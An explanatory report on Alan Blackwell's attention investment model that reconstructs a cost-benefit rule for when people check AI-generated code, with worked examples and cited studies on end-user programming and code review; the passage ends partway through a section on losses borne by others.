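# Does Blackwell's attention investment model predict that people will check AI-generated code too little?

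## Blackwell's attention investment model

The attention investment model describes how people decide whether to automate a task on a computer or keep doing it by hand. Alan Blackwell, who studies human-computer interaction at the University of Cambridge, set it out most fully in *First Steps in Programming* (2002). The model belongs to the psychology of programming, the study of how people write and understand programs. It treats concentration as something a person can invest. Writing a program takes a lot of concentration now but may reduce how much a chore needs later. The 2002 paper does not discuss machine-written code, and applying the model to checking such code requires further premises that are not Blackwell's.

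Most software can do more of its users' work than they let it do. In a word processor, a writer can define a paragraph style once and later change every paragraph that uses it by editing the style. Many writers instead format each paragraph by hand, including some who know that styles exist. In *Investment of Attention as an Analytic Approach to Cognitive Dimensions* (1999), the workshop paper in which the model first took shape, Blackwell and Green explain this as the avoidance of a gamble. Defining a style takes the writer away from the text and into a less familiar part of the program, and it may not save any work. Looking for a feature one has never used is a worse bet, because the feature may not exist.

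The idea grew out of case studies of repetitive office work such as word processing, according to *Inference and direct manipulation*, a Cambridge project page from the Crucible Network. The model is meant to explain the behaviour of both professionals and novices with a single mechanism, and to attribute the difference between them to experience. Blackwell wanted to avoid the simpler explanation that some people can program and others cannot.

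### What Blackwell counts as programming

An end-user programmer is someone who writes or commissions a program for their own use, whatever their skill. Blackwell broadens the idea and proposes that every computer user is a potential programmer. People talk of programming their video recorders, microwave ovens and boiler controls, and he asks what these activities have in common with professional programming, without arguing over whether they count as programming. In both, he answers, the user gives up direct manipulation and relies on some notation to express an abstraction.

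In direct manipulation, a person acts on visible objects and sees the result at once, as when dragging a file into a folder. The screen always shows the current state, each action has a single visible effect, and restoring the display also restores the situation. These properties may not hold for a program. Someone who sets a video recorder on Monday to record a broadcast on Thursday cannot watch the recording happen while setting the timer. Blackwell calls this abstraction over time. A program can also abstract over a class of situations, where one instruction covers many cases and most of them are out of sight.

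His example of how this goes wrong is the keyboard macro, a stored sequence of keystrokes replayed on demand. A user can move the cursor to the end of a line by pressing the right arrow key repeatedly, but the same presses fail when the macro replays them on a line of a different length. The "end of line" key would have worked on every line, but to see that, the user had to think about lines they were not looking at.

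Programming takes effort and carries risk because a person can't see everything a program might affect. With direct manipulation, they can rule out many side effects by looking. Blackwell links this difficulty to the frame problem in artificial intelligence, the problem of limiting how far the effects of an action might reach. Even defining a paragraph style involves deciding on the intended result, allowing for varying circumstances, and handling the cases that come out wrong, as professional developers do on a larger scale.

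### Attention as the currency

Blackwell measures costs and benefits in attention units, which are nominal amounts of concentration added up over time. Ten minutes of hard thought therefore uses more units than ten minutes of half-attentive clicking. The model leaves out money, so the price of the software is not a cost, and a fee for the finished work is an external reward.

The comparison involves four quantities. Cost is the attention a person needs to get the work done. Investment is attention spent towards a possible reward. Payoff is the reduction in future cost that results from the investment. Risk is the probability that the investment brings no payoff or adds further costs.

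Blackwell and Green illustrate the trade-off with a telephone. One of them, who has a poor memory for numbers, starts to dial his co-author on a new telephone, then stops to ask himself whether he will often call this number from there. If so, he puts off the call, learns how to program a quick-dial code and stores the number. This takes more attention than the call would have, and he can recover that attention only through later calls.

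Blackwell describes the decision as an investment equation, but in words rather than as a formula. To illustrate it with invented figures, suppose that correcting a document by hand takes 100 attention units and setting up an automatic correction takes 20. If the automatic correction fails, the person has spent the 20 units and still has to spend the 100. With a failure probability of p, the expected total is therefore 20 + 100p, and automation is the better choice as long as p is below 0.8. If a failure also does damage that takes another 60 units to repair, the expected total becomes 20 + 160p and the limit drops to 0.5. A short document that needs only 15 units of manual correction is not worth automating at any level of risk, because the setup alone takes 20.

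None of Blackwell's four quantities corresponds to the figure of 60. His definition of risk mentions additional future costs, but it measures the probability of incurring them, not their size. Blackwell comes closer to accounting for size in his lecture notes, *Usability of Programming Languages* (2011), where he observes that a severe bug can make a program do more harm than good, so that the net return on the investment is negative. Anyone who applies the model to mistakes of very unequal seriousness has to add the size of the loss separately.

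### The estimates are the user's own

People facing such a choice don't know the true figures, so they estimate them from what they can see and from past experience. Blackwell concludes that an end user's behavior may look irrational to an experienced programmer but be rational given that user's past. He gives the example of someone who stays up late to press "record" on a video recorder instead of setting the timer. Staying up is tedious but has a known cost, whereas the person may doubt that the timer will work (a high estimate of risk) or not want to learn the controls (a high estimate of cost).

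An initial estimate can also rule out an option altogether. In Blackwell's simulation of the model, a course of action that looks very costly or very risky at the outset may never be broken down into steps. He takes this to represent people who would never consider a programming solution. Such people have little chance to find out if they are wrong about the cost.

Blackwell speaks more readily of error in the lecture notes. He writes that people avoid programming because they over-estimate its costs or the risk of a negative return, while some professionals under-estimate the costs and over-estimate the benefits. This is compatible with people weighing cost against payoff sensibly, since the estimates they start from can still be badly wrong. But it makes the model harder to test than it first appears, because some set of estimates will fit almost any choice. When someone declines to automate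 a task, we can't tell from that choice alone whether they expected a high cost, a high risk or a low payoff. Testing the model therefore requires measuring what people believed before they chose.

### How the simulation reaches a decision

The model also exists as a computer program. Sam Staton built a prototype with Blackwell in the summer of 2001 and documented how it worked in *An agent architecture for simulation of end-users in programming-like tasks* (2005). The simulated user has a document in which a spelling error recurs an unknown number of times. The user can step through the text and correct each instance. This is direct manipulation, which takes a moderate amount of attention and carries little risk because the user watches every change. The user can instead run a search-and-replace command, which is a program in Blackwell's broad sense. The command may fix every instance at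 once, but it may also alter text that the user wanted to keep, or miss instances that have a capital letter or a different ending.

In the program, each "agent" (a small software component, unrelated to the AI coding agents of the 2020s) represents a possible course of action. The program breaks a large goal into smaller ones, each with its own agent, until the steps are simple enough to carry out. It ranks all the agents on a single agenda by estimated return, taking into account the quality of the information behind each estimate. Only the top agent is active, because a person can attend to only one place at a time.

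At the start, the program doesn't know how long the document is or how often the error occurs, so it is uncertain how much attention manual correction would take. In the model, reducing uncertainty reduces risk, so the best first move is to look at the document. Blackwell calls this prospecting, after the digging of a trial hole to find out whether a site is worth a gold mine. Prospecting means spending attention to learn how much attention an action would take, or what it would yield, before choosing it. One agent may propose scanning some of the text and another glancing at the scrollbar, and the program next does whichever is expected to improve the estimates more.

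Each time the program investigates, it updates its estimates. Eventually the expected value of investigating further falls below that of acting, and the program acts. It needs no separate rule for when to stop, since it compares prospecting and acting by expected value. It corrects a short document by hand because search and replace would save too little work. In a longer document, the search-and-replace dialogue may rise to the top of the agenda. Correcting by hand also yields information, so the program can still switch to search and replace if the errors keep coming. It can also abandon search and replace if that begins to look too risky.

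Thinking also uses attention, since breaking a goal into steps, re-ordering the agenda and deciding whether to prospect further all draw on the same supply. The program therefore handles situations with unlimited possible consequences by acting once further thought is worth less than acting. A user who behaves like this will often reasonably settle for a rough estimate, because a better one would take more attention than it is likely to save.

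Staton's notes give the arithmetic. Every agent has a cost, a benefit and a payoff, and the program combines them into a balance:

balance = benefit + payoff − cost

Staton uses "payoff" more narrowly than Blackwell does, to mean only the effort that an action saves by bringing in knowledge, which allows a better choice of strategy. Effort saved by changing the outside world, such as by correcting a word, counts as the benefit instead. Glancing at the scrollbar can therefore have a large payoff even though it corrects nothing. The program represents these quantities as probability distributions and compares their means. When two actions have nearly the same balance, a small difference in what the simulated user perceives can markedly change what it does next.

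The program simplifies human work by leaving out accuracy, which matters for any attempt to use the model elsewhere. The simulated user must achieve the goal completely, as if failure required infinite effort, so it can choose how to remove the misspellings but not whether to leave some in. Staton saw the difficulty, and discusses a secretary whose boss wants the misspelt words in a very long document replaced. A secretary who took that goal literally might never finish, since it is hard to guarantee a text without mistakes. Staton therefore redefines the goal as "to act as a secretary", so that the embarrassment and discipline that follow careless work count as effort too. That might well be right, but it makes the required level of accuracy depend on how effort is defined, which the program does not address.

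### Risk in the 1999 version

Blackwell and Green had already described a simulation of the same spelling task, set in the simple word processor WordPad, and they gave risk a larger part in it. An action could attract the user's attention by making progress, by reducing the attention needed later, or by reducing the chance of losing what the user had already invested. Their example is saving the file, which corrects no misspellings and makes no later correction quicker but protects the work done so far, so it can briefly draw the user away from the main task.

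Their simulated user also weighed risks unevenly. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes how people's choices under risk differ from what a calculation of averages would recommend. Blackwell and Green took from it a bias against severe consequences, even when they are unlikely, and a weaker bias in favour of large gains. Under such a bias, a one per cent chance of wrecking a document counts for more than one hundredth of the damage. Such a user will sometimes stay with manual methods even when automation would be better on average.

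Staton's program compared means and left out the bias that gives extra weight to small risks of severe harm. Staton mentions Tversky and Kahneman only as the source of a possible improvement, and the 2002 paper does not discuss prospect theory. So the model has one version with this bias and one without it, and their predictions will differ most where failures are rare and serious.

The 1999 paper also discusses checking, but only people's checks of their own work. Someone who copies information from one document to another has to look back and forth. Each switch takes attention, so people try to remember more each time, which raises the perceived risk of error. They may then proofread, test the result with something like a set of totals, or accept a certain level of error.

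Blackwell and Green work through the case of Sue, an imaginary programmer who writes Java code from a printed design diagram. Red arrows have a special meaning in the diagram, but all the lines look alike on the printout. Sue has often made mistakes because of this, so whenever she comes to one of these arrows, she opens the diagram on her screen to check its colour. They note that the check would take less attention if the diagram were always visible next to the code. In this example, checking is an investment of attention, and it seems worthwhile to Sue because she remembers her own mistakes.

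### How well supported the model is

There is little direct evidence for the model. Blackwell reports that the simulation reproduces a range of observed user actions on the spelling task and explains them by previous experience. But the paper gives no figures for those observations, fits no parameters to human data, and does not compare the model with any alternative. The simulation's plausible behaviour shows that the ideas are precise enough to run as a program. It is much weaker evidence that people decide this way, because a crude habit, such as using search and replace on anything longer than two pages, would lead to similar behaviour on this one task.

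Blackwell himself points to a more rigorously tested theory, Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card's information foraging theory, which describes how people search for information and matched quantitative observations of human behaviour. He claims that attention investment offers "broad-brush" advice to the designers of programming tools and is rigorous enough to simulate small tasks, but says that larger programming tasks would take too many resources to simulate. A companion paper from the same year, *What is Programming?* (Blackwell, 2002), presents "one possibility for a cognitive model of programming", and Blackwell and Green had earlier called the characteristics they started from "rather conjectural".

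Attention is also hard to measure. The 2002 paper defines the attention unit but gives no procedure for measuring it in a person at work. Staton offers time taken as a simple approximation, but this loses the distinction between hard thought and idle clicking that the unit was meant to capture. Without a better measure, the model is of little use for predicting how much people will automate. It can still predict that they will automate less when setup looks harder or failure looks more likely, and more when they expect to repeat the task.

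Later researchers have used the model more than they have tested it. Blackwell writes in his lecture notes that it has been applied extensively at Cambridge, Microsoft and Oregon State University, where Margaret Burnett and colleagues drew on it to encourage spreadsheet users to test their formulas. *Publications*, Blackwell's annotated list of his work, includes a 2023 paper with Tanya Morris that applies the model's principles to a graphical front end for a large language model.

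*The domestic economy* (Rode, Toye and Blackwell, 2005), one of the studies that did observe people, raised a problem with the model's scope. The researchers followed eight families' use of video recorders for two weeks, interviewing them before and after and collecting diaries from every member old enough to write. Family members traded programming expertise, and it mattered who was a parent and who was a child. The researchers concluded that work on end-user programming should take the household as its unit, whereas the 2002 model has one person with one supply of attention. If a teenager sets the timer so that a parent need not stay up, the teenager uses attention to save the parent's. Blackwell and Green had noticed the same thing in larger groups of programmers, where the return on an investment often goes to someone other than the person who made it. The simulation cannot represent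 this, because it has only one user. Blackwell has continued to work on this gap. According to his list, a 2025 paper with Sophie Claxton on people who write scripts to help someone else use online services sets out a "joint utility model of attention investment".

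## The decision to check generated code as an investment of attention

Someone who asks an AI system for a script does not have to write it, so the largest investment of attention in Blackwell's comparison shrinks to the effort of describing the task. There is still a risk that the script does something the user did not intend, which the user can discover by checking it now or from its results later. Checking means anything a person does to find out whether code does what they want, from glancing at the output to reading every line. It excludes formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets a specification.

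Like the investments Blackwell described, checking generated code takes concentration now and may save more later, or may save none. The inequality for checking below is this report's reconstruction from Blackwell's model, not Blackwell's own.

The closest published application of Blackwell's model concerns AI output other than code. In *"Over-the-Hood" AI Inclusivity Bugs* (2025), three teams that build AI products searched their own designs for features that would fail some of their users. In 10 of 27 cases where people might find AI output hard to interpret, the teams expected the problem to affect risk-averse users in particular. One team reasoned that Abi, an imagined user, would want the benefits of the output but expect to waste time on it. The researchers found this consistent with Blackwell's model. Because these are designers' predictions rather than observations of users, they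 show that the model is easy to extend to AI output, but not that the extension is correct.

### Two places for a check

Checking code before accepting it is a form of prospecting, and is useful only if the result could change what the user does with the code. A user who would run the code whatever they found gains nothing by checking it first.

A user can also check the code after deciding to keep it. The check is then a separate investment whose payoff is avoiding trouble later. An accountant who already relies on a generated script for the monthly accounts might spend an hour testing it before the next run. Blackwell and Green modelled saving a file as the same kind of investment in their simulation.

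The simplest calculation is the same before a user accepts the code and after other work depends on it, but the options differ. Before accepting the code, the user can still discard it and do the job by hand. Afterwards, that may no longer be possible, leaving a choice between repairing an error now and dealing with it later.

### The checking rule

The reconstruction needs five quantities, all of them the user's own estimates:

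- q is the probability that the code contains a consequential error.
- d is the detection rate, the probability that the check finds an error that is there.
- L is the later cost to the user if the error slips through.
- r is the cost of repairing the error now.
- c is the cost of the check.

Without a check, the expected cost is qL. With a check, the user always pays c. If there is an error, the user also pays r when the check finds it and L when the check misses it. The expected cost is therefore c + q[dr + (1 − d)L]. Subtracting the second error cost from the first gives the expected saving, and the check is worthwhile when that saving exceeds its cost:

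q · d · (L − r) > c

Dividing through gives the checking threshold, the estimated error probability above which a check is worth its attention cost:

q* = c / (d · (L − r))

Suppose that a check takes 10 minutes and finds half of all consequential errors, that a missed error takes up 240 minutes later, and that a repair now takes 20 minutes. Minutes are a crude stand-in for attention units. The threshold error rate for checking is 10 / (0.5 × 220), or about 9%. A user who expects errors 5% of the time skips the check, because it would take 10 minutes to save an expected 5.5. At an estimated error rate of 20%, the expected saving is 22 minutes, so the user checks.

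A check is a risky investment in Blackwell's sense. In the 5% case, only one check in forty finds anything. The other thirty-nine may reassure the user, but they save no work. Risk aversion could therefore lead people to check less if they dislike wasting effort, or more if they dislike nasty surprises.

The difference between L and r matters as much as the size of the loss. Blackwell and Green describe a programmer who can't remember the order in which a command takes its inputs. The programmer can look it up in a manual, or guess and wait for the compiler (the program that translates code into runnable form) to report a mistake. If the compiler is certain to catch the mistake, and fixing it then will be no harder than fixing it now, L equals r and looking up the order saves nothing. Errors that surface late are harder to fix because people lose track of where things came from. Blackwell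 and Green's imaginary programmer Sue sometimes leaves a line of code half finished. If she forgets it until the compiler reports an error, she needs a long time to find the matching place in her design diagrams, because nothing in the code refers back to them.

For some code the threshold exceeds 100%, so no estimate of the error rate would justify the check. If the missed error in the example cost 30 minutes instead of 240, the check would save at most 5 minutes on average, even if the code were certain to be wrong, and that is less time than the check takes. This is often true of throwaway scripts whose mistakes are easy to fix by hand.

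The rule also assumes at most one consequential error, a repair that works, and a check that never raises a false alarm. And it treats the code as a single piece, which matters for coding agents (AI systems that write, run and change code over many steps with limited human input). If each of ten steps independently has a 2% chance of going wrong, no step reaches the 9% threshold when the user judges them one at a time. But the chance that at least one has gone wrong is about 18%, so one 10-minute check of all ten steps would be worthwhile if it had the same detection rate.

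*When Should Users Check?* (2025) models when users should confirm an agent's steps. It too counts only time as a cost, and leaves real-world costs and safety to later work. The paper suggests estimating each step's chance of being correct from performance in actual use, since benchmark scores can overstate it. It also predicts that as agents improve and errors become rare, checking will do less to catch errors and more to keep users' trust in line with the agent's reliability. The inequality has no term for that benefit, which is a form of prospecting because checking code now improves the estimate of q for later code.

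### Choosing among checks

People can usually check generated code in several ways. A user might run the code and see if the result looks sensible, try it on test inputs with known answers, or read every line. *Will Code Remain a Relevant User Interface for End-User Programming* (Sarkar, 2023) reproduces an error from earlier research that shows how these checks differ. When asked how many Super Bowls New Orleans had won, an AI model wrote a line of code that selected the games *hosted* by New Orleans and counted their winners. Running the code produces a believable number. Trying it on a city whose record the user knows would probably expose the mistake, as would reading the line, if the user can understand it.

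The figures below are invented, and L and r are as before. The last column is for a user who estimates a 15% chance of a consequential error.

| Check | Cost (minutes) | Detection rate | Checking threshold | Expected net saving at 15% (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the code once | 1 | 0.3 | 1.5% | 8.9 |
| Try test inputs | 10 | 0.5 | 9.1% | 6.5 |
| Read every line | 40 | 0.8 | 22.7% | −13.6 |

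Running the code is the best single choice for this user, although it misses most errors. Trying test inputs would also be worth the effort if it were the only check available. However, a clean run lowers the estimated error probability from 15% to about 11%, and it leaves less for the tests to find if both checks catch mostly the same errors. If the tests would catch every error visible in a run, they catch only two in seven of the errors that survive it. The error probability needed to justify testing then rises from 9% to about 16%. Because the remaining 11% is below that threshold, the user stops after the run.

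The check that takes the least attention can therefore be the only one people do, even when they know it is weak. On these figures, a user would go on to the tests only if their initial error estimate was above 21%, and then to reading every line only if it was above 46%. This result depends on how many of the same errors the run and the tests catch. If the tests caught half of whatever the run had missed, the threshold for running them would stay at 9% and the user in the example would continue.

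A check can also vary continuously in depth. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) formally models a worker who can hand a task to an AI system and then choose how deeply to verify the result. The first checks catch obvious errors, and deeper checking takes more effort, such as recomputing the answer independently. A worker who detects an error redoes the task, so the expected cost of correction is the probability of an error times the chance of detecting it times the cost of the work. This matches the q · d · r of the reconstruction. One of the paper's example cost functions is s + s²/2, where s is the depth of checking from 0 to 1. If that function is scaled so that one unit is 20 minutes, and depth is taken to equal the detection rate, the best depth for the running example is 11q − 1. The worker does not check at all if they estimate the probability of an error at below 9%, checks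 to a depth of 0.65 at 15%, and checks fully from about 18%.

That model treats verification as unnecessary when the worker does the task without AI, whereas Blackwell and Green's users proofread their own copying. If people also make mistakes, the model exaggerates how much more checking AI work needs than human work.

Users can also discard the code. *PA-User* (2026) simulates people who accept, verify or discard AI-generated content according to their trust in it, the stakes and a limited budget of effort. The stakes come from published surveys and range from 0.95 for medicine to 0.20 for casual explanations. If all stakes are zero, which corresponds to a case where missed errors do no extra harm, the simulated user always accepts. A check in the simulation is partly a check of where an item came from, which it reveals with 92% accuracy, so it differs somewhat from checking whether code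 works.

If the reconstruction includes the option of discarding the code, checking is worthwhile only within a middle range of error estimates. Suppose the user in the base example could do the whole job by hand, without mistakes, in 45 minutes. They would accept the code unchecked if their error estimate was below 9%, check it between 9% and 27%, and discard it above that. If the job took only 20 minutes by hand, they would never check, because either accepting or discarding would always take less time on average. A lack of checking therefore doesn't prove that people trust generated code, since some of those who don't check it have stopped using it.

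### Four premises

The rule can accommodate a great deal of checking or none. To predict that people will check generated code too little, the argument needs four premises:

1. Checking takes a noticeable amount of attention.
2. The expected payoff of a check looks small to the person who would make it.
3. People act on that comparison, at least roughly.
4. Checks find errors when people make them.

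How much attention it takes to check code depends on who checks it. A professional may see in seconds what a line of code does, while an end-user programmer may first have to learn part of a programming language. A claim about people in general would have to hold for both groups.

The payoff from checking can look small because errors seem rare or harmless, or because the check seems unlikely to find them. Drawing on earlier studies, Sarkar reports that end-user programmers commonly use incorrect or incomplete code if it automates part of their work. They correct some mistakes by hand and accept others that they see as irrelevant to the task. This makes a small payoff plausible for this group, but also suggests that they may often be right to expect little loss from errors.

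If people check little, that alone doesn't show that they weighed the effort of checking against the risk of errors. They may be following a habit or an employer's rule, or showing automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or miss what it misses, instead of looking for evidence oneself. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would have to vary the effort a check takes or the seriousness of an error and see whether the amount of checking changed. Under Blackwell's model, people should check more when checks get easier or errors get more serious, even if they don't explicitly calculate whether a check is worthwhile.

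Three of the premises lead to the prediction that people will check little. The fourth, about finding errors, helps determine whether that is *too* little. The answer depends on a standard, such as the user's own interest or that of everyone affected, and on whether more checking would have helped. If the detection rate is very low, more checking would hardly help. The user's belief about the detection rate also matters, whatever the true rate is. Someone who overestimates it may make a check that is not worth the effort and then trust the code too much.

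### Where the model predicts more checking

Other things being equal, people new to an AI coding tool should check its output more than experienced users do. They have reason to look closely at first, and less reason after a run of good results. The simulated user in Blackwell's program likewise begins by gathering information.

That could wear off quickly. Suppose a newcomer thinks the tool is equally likely to be good, with consequential errors in 2% of its scripts, or bad, with errors in 20%. Their estimate of the error rate is then 11%, above the 9% threshold of the base example, so they check. Each check that finds no error makes it a little more likely that the tool is good. After five such checks in a row, the estimate falls to 8.9% and the newcomer stops, although they still think there is a 38% chance that the tool is bad. Unless an error later causes visible trouble, they may never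 correct the estimate. A user who took account of what they learn from each check about future scripts would keep checking for longer, as Blackwell's idea of prospecting would predict.

Inexperience can also keep people from reading code. Blackwell's simulated user may never explore an option that seems to require too much attention, and Blackwell and Green's simulated user considers only a few possible actions at a time. Someone who assumes they could not understand code may never think of reading it. A newcomer might then run a script several times and study its output carefully without opening the code.

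Severe risks should also lead to more checking. If the missed error in the base example caused 2,000 minutes of work instead of 240, the threshold would fall from 9% to 1%. The 1999 version of the model gives extra weight to severe consequences, so it predicts checking at even lower probabilities. At an estimated probability of 0.5%, the 10-minute check would save about 5 minutes on average, less than it takes, so a user who went by averages would skip it, but a user who treated the 0.5% as 2% would check. The effect is limited to losses that the user has thought of, and applies only to the extent that the user bears them.

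Sue's case shows a third reason to check, which is knowing where errors tend to occur. She checks only the arrows whose colour she often gets wrong. Suppose a check takes one minute and reliably shows whether an arrow is wrong, and a wrong arrow takes one minute to fix now but 30 minutes later. Checking then saves time on average if the chance of an error is above about 3%, and for these arrows it is well above that. The same minute spent on an ordinary line would probably be wasted.

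Someone who checks generated code may lack this kind of knowledge, because they did not make the mistakes and have no memory of making similar ones. The knowledge is very valuable when they can get it. In the earlier table, reading every line took 40 minutes and had a threshold of 23%. If 80% of the errors were in 10% of the code, and the user knew which 10%, reading only that part would take 4 minutes, find 64% of all errors, and lower the threshold to below 3%.

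### When automation costs almost nothing

Sarkar, a researcher at Microsoft, asks what happens to the attention investment model when the cost of automation falls to "zero, or near zero". The question follows from what he calls the generative shift hypothesis, which is that generative AI will lead end-user programmers to automate existing tasks more thoroughly, to automate new kinds of task, and to do so more often because generating code takes so little effort. He assumes this hypothesis in the essay and does not test it.

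Sarkar offers two possible answers. One is that the trade-off between costs and benefits will matter less, and people will decide whether to automate mainly on the basis of trust and agency, the feeling that they can act and bring about change. The other is that people will still trade attention now against attention later, but mainly in kinds of activity that do not yet exist.

The answers have different consequences for checking. Much of what people mean by trust can enter the inequality as a low estimate of q, but agency has no place in it because it is not a saving of attention. Someone might read generated code to feel in charge of it even when the expected saving did not justify the time. If many people did so, the reconstruction would predict less checking than actually occurs. New activities might instead reduce checking, since time spent on a script is no longer available for the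 other things the user could now be doing.

When automation takes little attention to set up, risk may also become the main term in Blackwell's comparison. In the earlier example of correcting a document, automation was the better choice up to a failure probability of 0.8. If the setup takes one attention unit instead of 20, the limit rises to 0.99. Trying automation is then rational at almost any risk of failure, provided that the user notices a failure and can then do the work by hand. If failures would go unnoticed without a check, the user has to spend attention on one, and the check may now take more attention than everything else combined.

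The problem is easier to see when someone generates many scripts. Suppose a person generates twenty a week, each with a 5% chance of a consequential error. Under the rule, they should skip the 10-minute check on every script, because checking them all would take 200 minutes and save only 110. They will then let through about one consequential error a week, but neither the skipped checks nor the errors show that they have misjudged anything.

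Better models should make this easier by lowering q, as long as people don't start asking for harder things. The Super Bowl mistake dates from the early 2020s, and the strongest models of late 2026 can often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But Sarkar warns against assuming that users' demands will stay the same. He compares them to traffic that fills the extra lanes when a road is widened, and to the demand for coal, which was observed in the nineteenth century to rise as engines became more efficient. If demands grow in this way, the error rate per script may fall more slowly than the models improve, and the loss from each error may grow.

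### Blackwell's later work

Blackwell's later writing on AI is mostly about which tools people should have. *Moral Codes* (Blackwell, 2024) has a chapter on AI that generates code. New Books Network's *Alan F. Blackwell, "Moral Codes"* summarises the book's thesis as a call for less AI and better programming languages, with "moral codes" standing for more open representations, access to learning and control over digital expression. Willard McCarty, who announced the book to the Humanist Discussion Group in 2023, described its starting point as the need to instruct computers, understand what they are doing and change them on our own terms.

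This thesis is a proposal about design and doesn't predict how much people will check, but it implies that code users can read should take less attention to check, and that they should find more of its errors. Sarkar makes a related point about spreadsheets: a user who sees that a total comes from the standard SUM function can rely on a familiar procedure that a trusted company has already tested. In the reconstruction, a readable notation lowers c and raises d, both of which lower the threshold.

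Blackwell's 2023 paper with Tanya Morris applied the attention investment model to language models, but none of his published work is known to apply it to the decision to check generated code. His 2025 paper with Sophie Claxton, in the *Proceedings of the 36th Annual Workshop* of the Psychology of Programming Interest Group (PPIG), takes a different approach that comes close to addressing that decision. It describes a browser extension for people who struggle with online services. Volunteers write step-by-step workflows, and the extension either explains the steps to the person who needs help or carries them out.

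The volunteers may make mistakes, and the people they help may lack the knowledge or confidence to notice. Claxton and Blackwell therefore have the software estimate when something has gone wrong, using signs such as long gaps between mouse movements. The software then compares the expected gains and losses from raising the possible error, either by asking the person or by leaving a note for the volunteer. A false alarm wastes the volunteer's time, while an unreported fault may affect everyone who uses the workflow afterwards. The calculation counts losses to all of these people, whereas L in the checking inequality covers only the loss an error causes the user who decides whether to check.

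## When little checking is too little

A user who follows the checking inequality skips a check only when they expect it to take more attention than it would save, so by their own estimates they never check too little.

Taken alone, the attention investment model therefore predicts that people will check code selectively, where errors seem likely, serious and easy to find. For example, an accountant would test the script behind the monthly accounts, but would not read a script that renames holiday photos before running it. Professional reviewers also describe themselves as selective. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey about reviewing proposed code changes, 50.9% of those who answered about both human-written and AI-written changes said they scrutinise the AI-written ones more strictly.

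Under-verification means checking less than a stated standard requires. One standard is the user's own interest, which justifies a check if it would save the user more attention than it takes, given the true error rate, detection rate and losses. A wider standard is the interest of everyone affected, which adds other people's losses to the same calculation.

Blackwell's model predicts that people will check selectively. It follows that they will check too little only if they also underestimate how worthwhile checks are, or if part of the loss from unchecked errors falls on other people. The model implies neither condition. People might also skip checks they believe are worthwhile, but that would be evidence against the model.

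### Skipping a check can be right

*The State of the Art in End-User Software Engineering*, a survey by Ko, Abraham and colleagues, including Blackwell, treats testing as "yet another investment of attention". It argues that carefully analysing what a program must do would be a poor investment for people who can adjust the program as they go or return to doing the job by hand, so those who skip this analysis are not being lazy or careless. The survey is about programs people write themselves, but the argument is at least as strong for generated code, since another attempt takes so little effort.

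Throwaway scripts are the clearest case where little checking is enough. Sarkar notes that end-user programmers often write a script to clean or transform one set of data, use it once and discard it. Suppose someone has 300 addresses to reformat, which would take 50 minutes by hand at 10 seconds each. A generated script handles 270 and leaves the other 30 visibly unchanged, and the user finishes those by hand in 5 minutes. A 10-minute check could have saved at most those 5 minutes, so the user was right to accept a program they knew was incomplete. This works only because the failures are visible. If the script had made plausible-looking errors in 30 addresses, the user would have had to look through all 300 to find them.

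Sarkar's evidence that people knowingly accept imperfect programs comes from a study of spreadsheet users. In *No half-measures*, Pandita, Parnin and colleagues (2018) analysed 111 solutions to each of four Excel tasks, which people completed with and without tools. Neither approach was consistently faster or more accurate. In some cases, tool users took nearly twice as long and relied on tools too much, which led to errors in 95% of solutions. Using a tool for part of a task could also be worse than not using one, so the mix of scripting and manual work that suits the address list will not suit every job.

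Sarkar's reading is that these users accepted the errors knowingly, but the error rates don't establish that. A wrong figure in a finished spreadsheet looks the same whether its author let it stand or never saw it. The researchers' own term, "over-relied", suggests that some of the errors went unnoticed. Users may be using their attention well when they see an error and judge it harmless, but they can't have made that judgement about an error they missed.

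Computer security is a close parallel. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argues that people who ignore security advice are usually behaving rationally. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses 10 hours. Even advice that prevented every attack would use more time than it saved if it took each user more than 0.98 seconds a day. Herley counts the time spent and saved by all users, so following slower advice would be a mistake for users as a whole too.

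The same method can favour checking when errors are more common. Someone who uses one generated script a week, with a 5% chance of a consequential error in each, can expect two or three such errors a year. That is far more often than Herley's users fall victim to the attack, so a check can take much longer and still be worthwhile.

### When the user misjudges the odds

In the base example, a 10-minute check finds half of all consequential errors, and catching one saves 220 minutes. Suppose the true error rate is 15% but the user believes it is 5%. They expect the check to save only 5.5 minutes, so they skip it. It would have saved 16.5 minutes on average, or 6.5 after subtracting the time it takes, so the user checks too little by the standard of their own interest.

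Mistakes about the other quantities can also lead to too little checking. A user who knew the true error rate would still wrongly skip the check if they thought it would take 20 minutes, or if they estimated the loss from a missed error at 120 minutes instead of 240.

A wrong estimate matters only if it leads to the wrong choice. Someone who believes the error rate is 1% when it is 5% is still right to skip the check, because both figures are below the 9% threshold. Users can also check too much. If they believe the rate is 15% when it is 5%, they spend 10 minutes to save an expected 5.5. Misjudgement therefore leads to too little checking overall only if people tend to be too optimistic about the code or too pessimistic about checking it.

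There is some evidence of optimism. In a coarse summary of the research, Ko and colleagues describe professionals' testing as "cautious" and end users' as "overconfident". Overconfidence in a weak check can be enough to stop a user from doing a better one. If a run catches 30% of errors, as in the earlier table, a clean run lowers the chance of an error only from 15% to 11%, and it is worth spending 10 minutes on tests that would catch half of the remaining errors. But a user who believes that a run catches 80% of errors will think the remaining chance is about 3% and stop there.

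*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study, surveyed 116 professional developers in Bangladesh and observed 14 at work. Of those surveyed, 99.1% had accepted AI-generated code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. This figure includes everyone who had done so even once, so it doesn't by itself show that developers check too little. If only 1% of accepted code contained such a bug, more than 99% of developers would have accepted at least one bug after 500 acceptances, even if they had made every decision well.

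The same survey linked careful reading to fewer accepted bugs. This suggests that reading helps, although the answers are self-reports and careful readers may differ from other developers in other respects. The survey doesn't show whether reading saved more time than it took. To show that people misjudge the odds of an error, researchers would have to ask them for their estimates and compare these with the errors actually present.

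### When other people bear the loss

Suppose instead that the user's estimates are correct. The error rate is 5%, and a missed error costs 2,400 minutes in total, of which the user bears 240. The user also spends 20 minutes on any repair, as before. The check is worth 59.5 minutes to everyone together but only 5.5 minutes to the user, so even a well-informed user skips it.

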